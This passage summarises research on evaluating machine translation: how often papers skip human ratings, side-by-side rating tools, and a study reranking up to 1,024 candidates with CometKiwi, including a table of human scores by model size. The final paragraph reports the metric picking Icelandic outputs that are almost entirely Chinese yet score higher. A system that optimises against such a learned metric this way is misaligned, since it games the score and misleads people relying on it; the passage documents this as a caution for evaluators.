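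A reader can do the first step from the paper alone, but the rest require the system's outputs. Researchers skip the fourth step most often. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the main 2025 computational linguistics conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They argue that this is partly because rating software is hard to set up. Five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to get a small example working in their free tool, which can assign translations at random and check that raters are paying attention.

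Showing raters several translations at once also saves time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100. When they saw three translations side by side instead of one, the time per translated passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two raters fell from 20 to 17 points. At that speed, rating 100 passages from a starting model, a trained model and a human translator would take about four and a half hours. A translation's score dropped very slightly when a stronger one appeared beside it, so the translations shown together should vary.

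*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* is a good example of much of this procedure, although it selects outputs instead of training on a reward. CometKiwi chose among as many as 1,024 candidates and played no part in the evaluation. For the human ratings, four bilingual annotators scored English-to-Japanese translations of 50 random passages for each size of model:

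| Model size (parameters) | Human score, one candidate | Human score, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Small models with many candidates could match or beat larger models with one candidate on the learned metrics, but never on BLEU or chrF++. The human ratings support the learned metrics. Raters scored the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates slightly higher than the 32-billion-parameter model with one.

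This seems to contradict Kovacs and colleagues, who found that choosing by a single metric rarely helped. The baselines probably explain much of the difference. The baseline here was a single random sample at a temperature of 1, which is usually worse than the greedy output that Kovacs and colleagues used, and most of these models were also weaker translators. Even with only 50 passages, the gains for the smaller models are unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-point gain for the largest is less certain.

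The English-to-Icelandic translations had no human ratings, and every learned metric rose steadily as the number of candidates grew. But chrF++ fell for all but the largest model, so the researchers read the outputs. One example was a sentence about prison oversight. With one candidate, the output was broken Icelandic and had a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 256 candidates was partly in Chinese and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.
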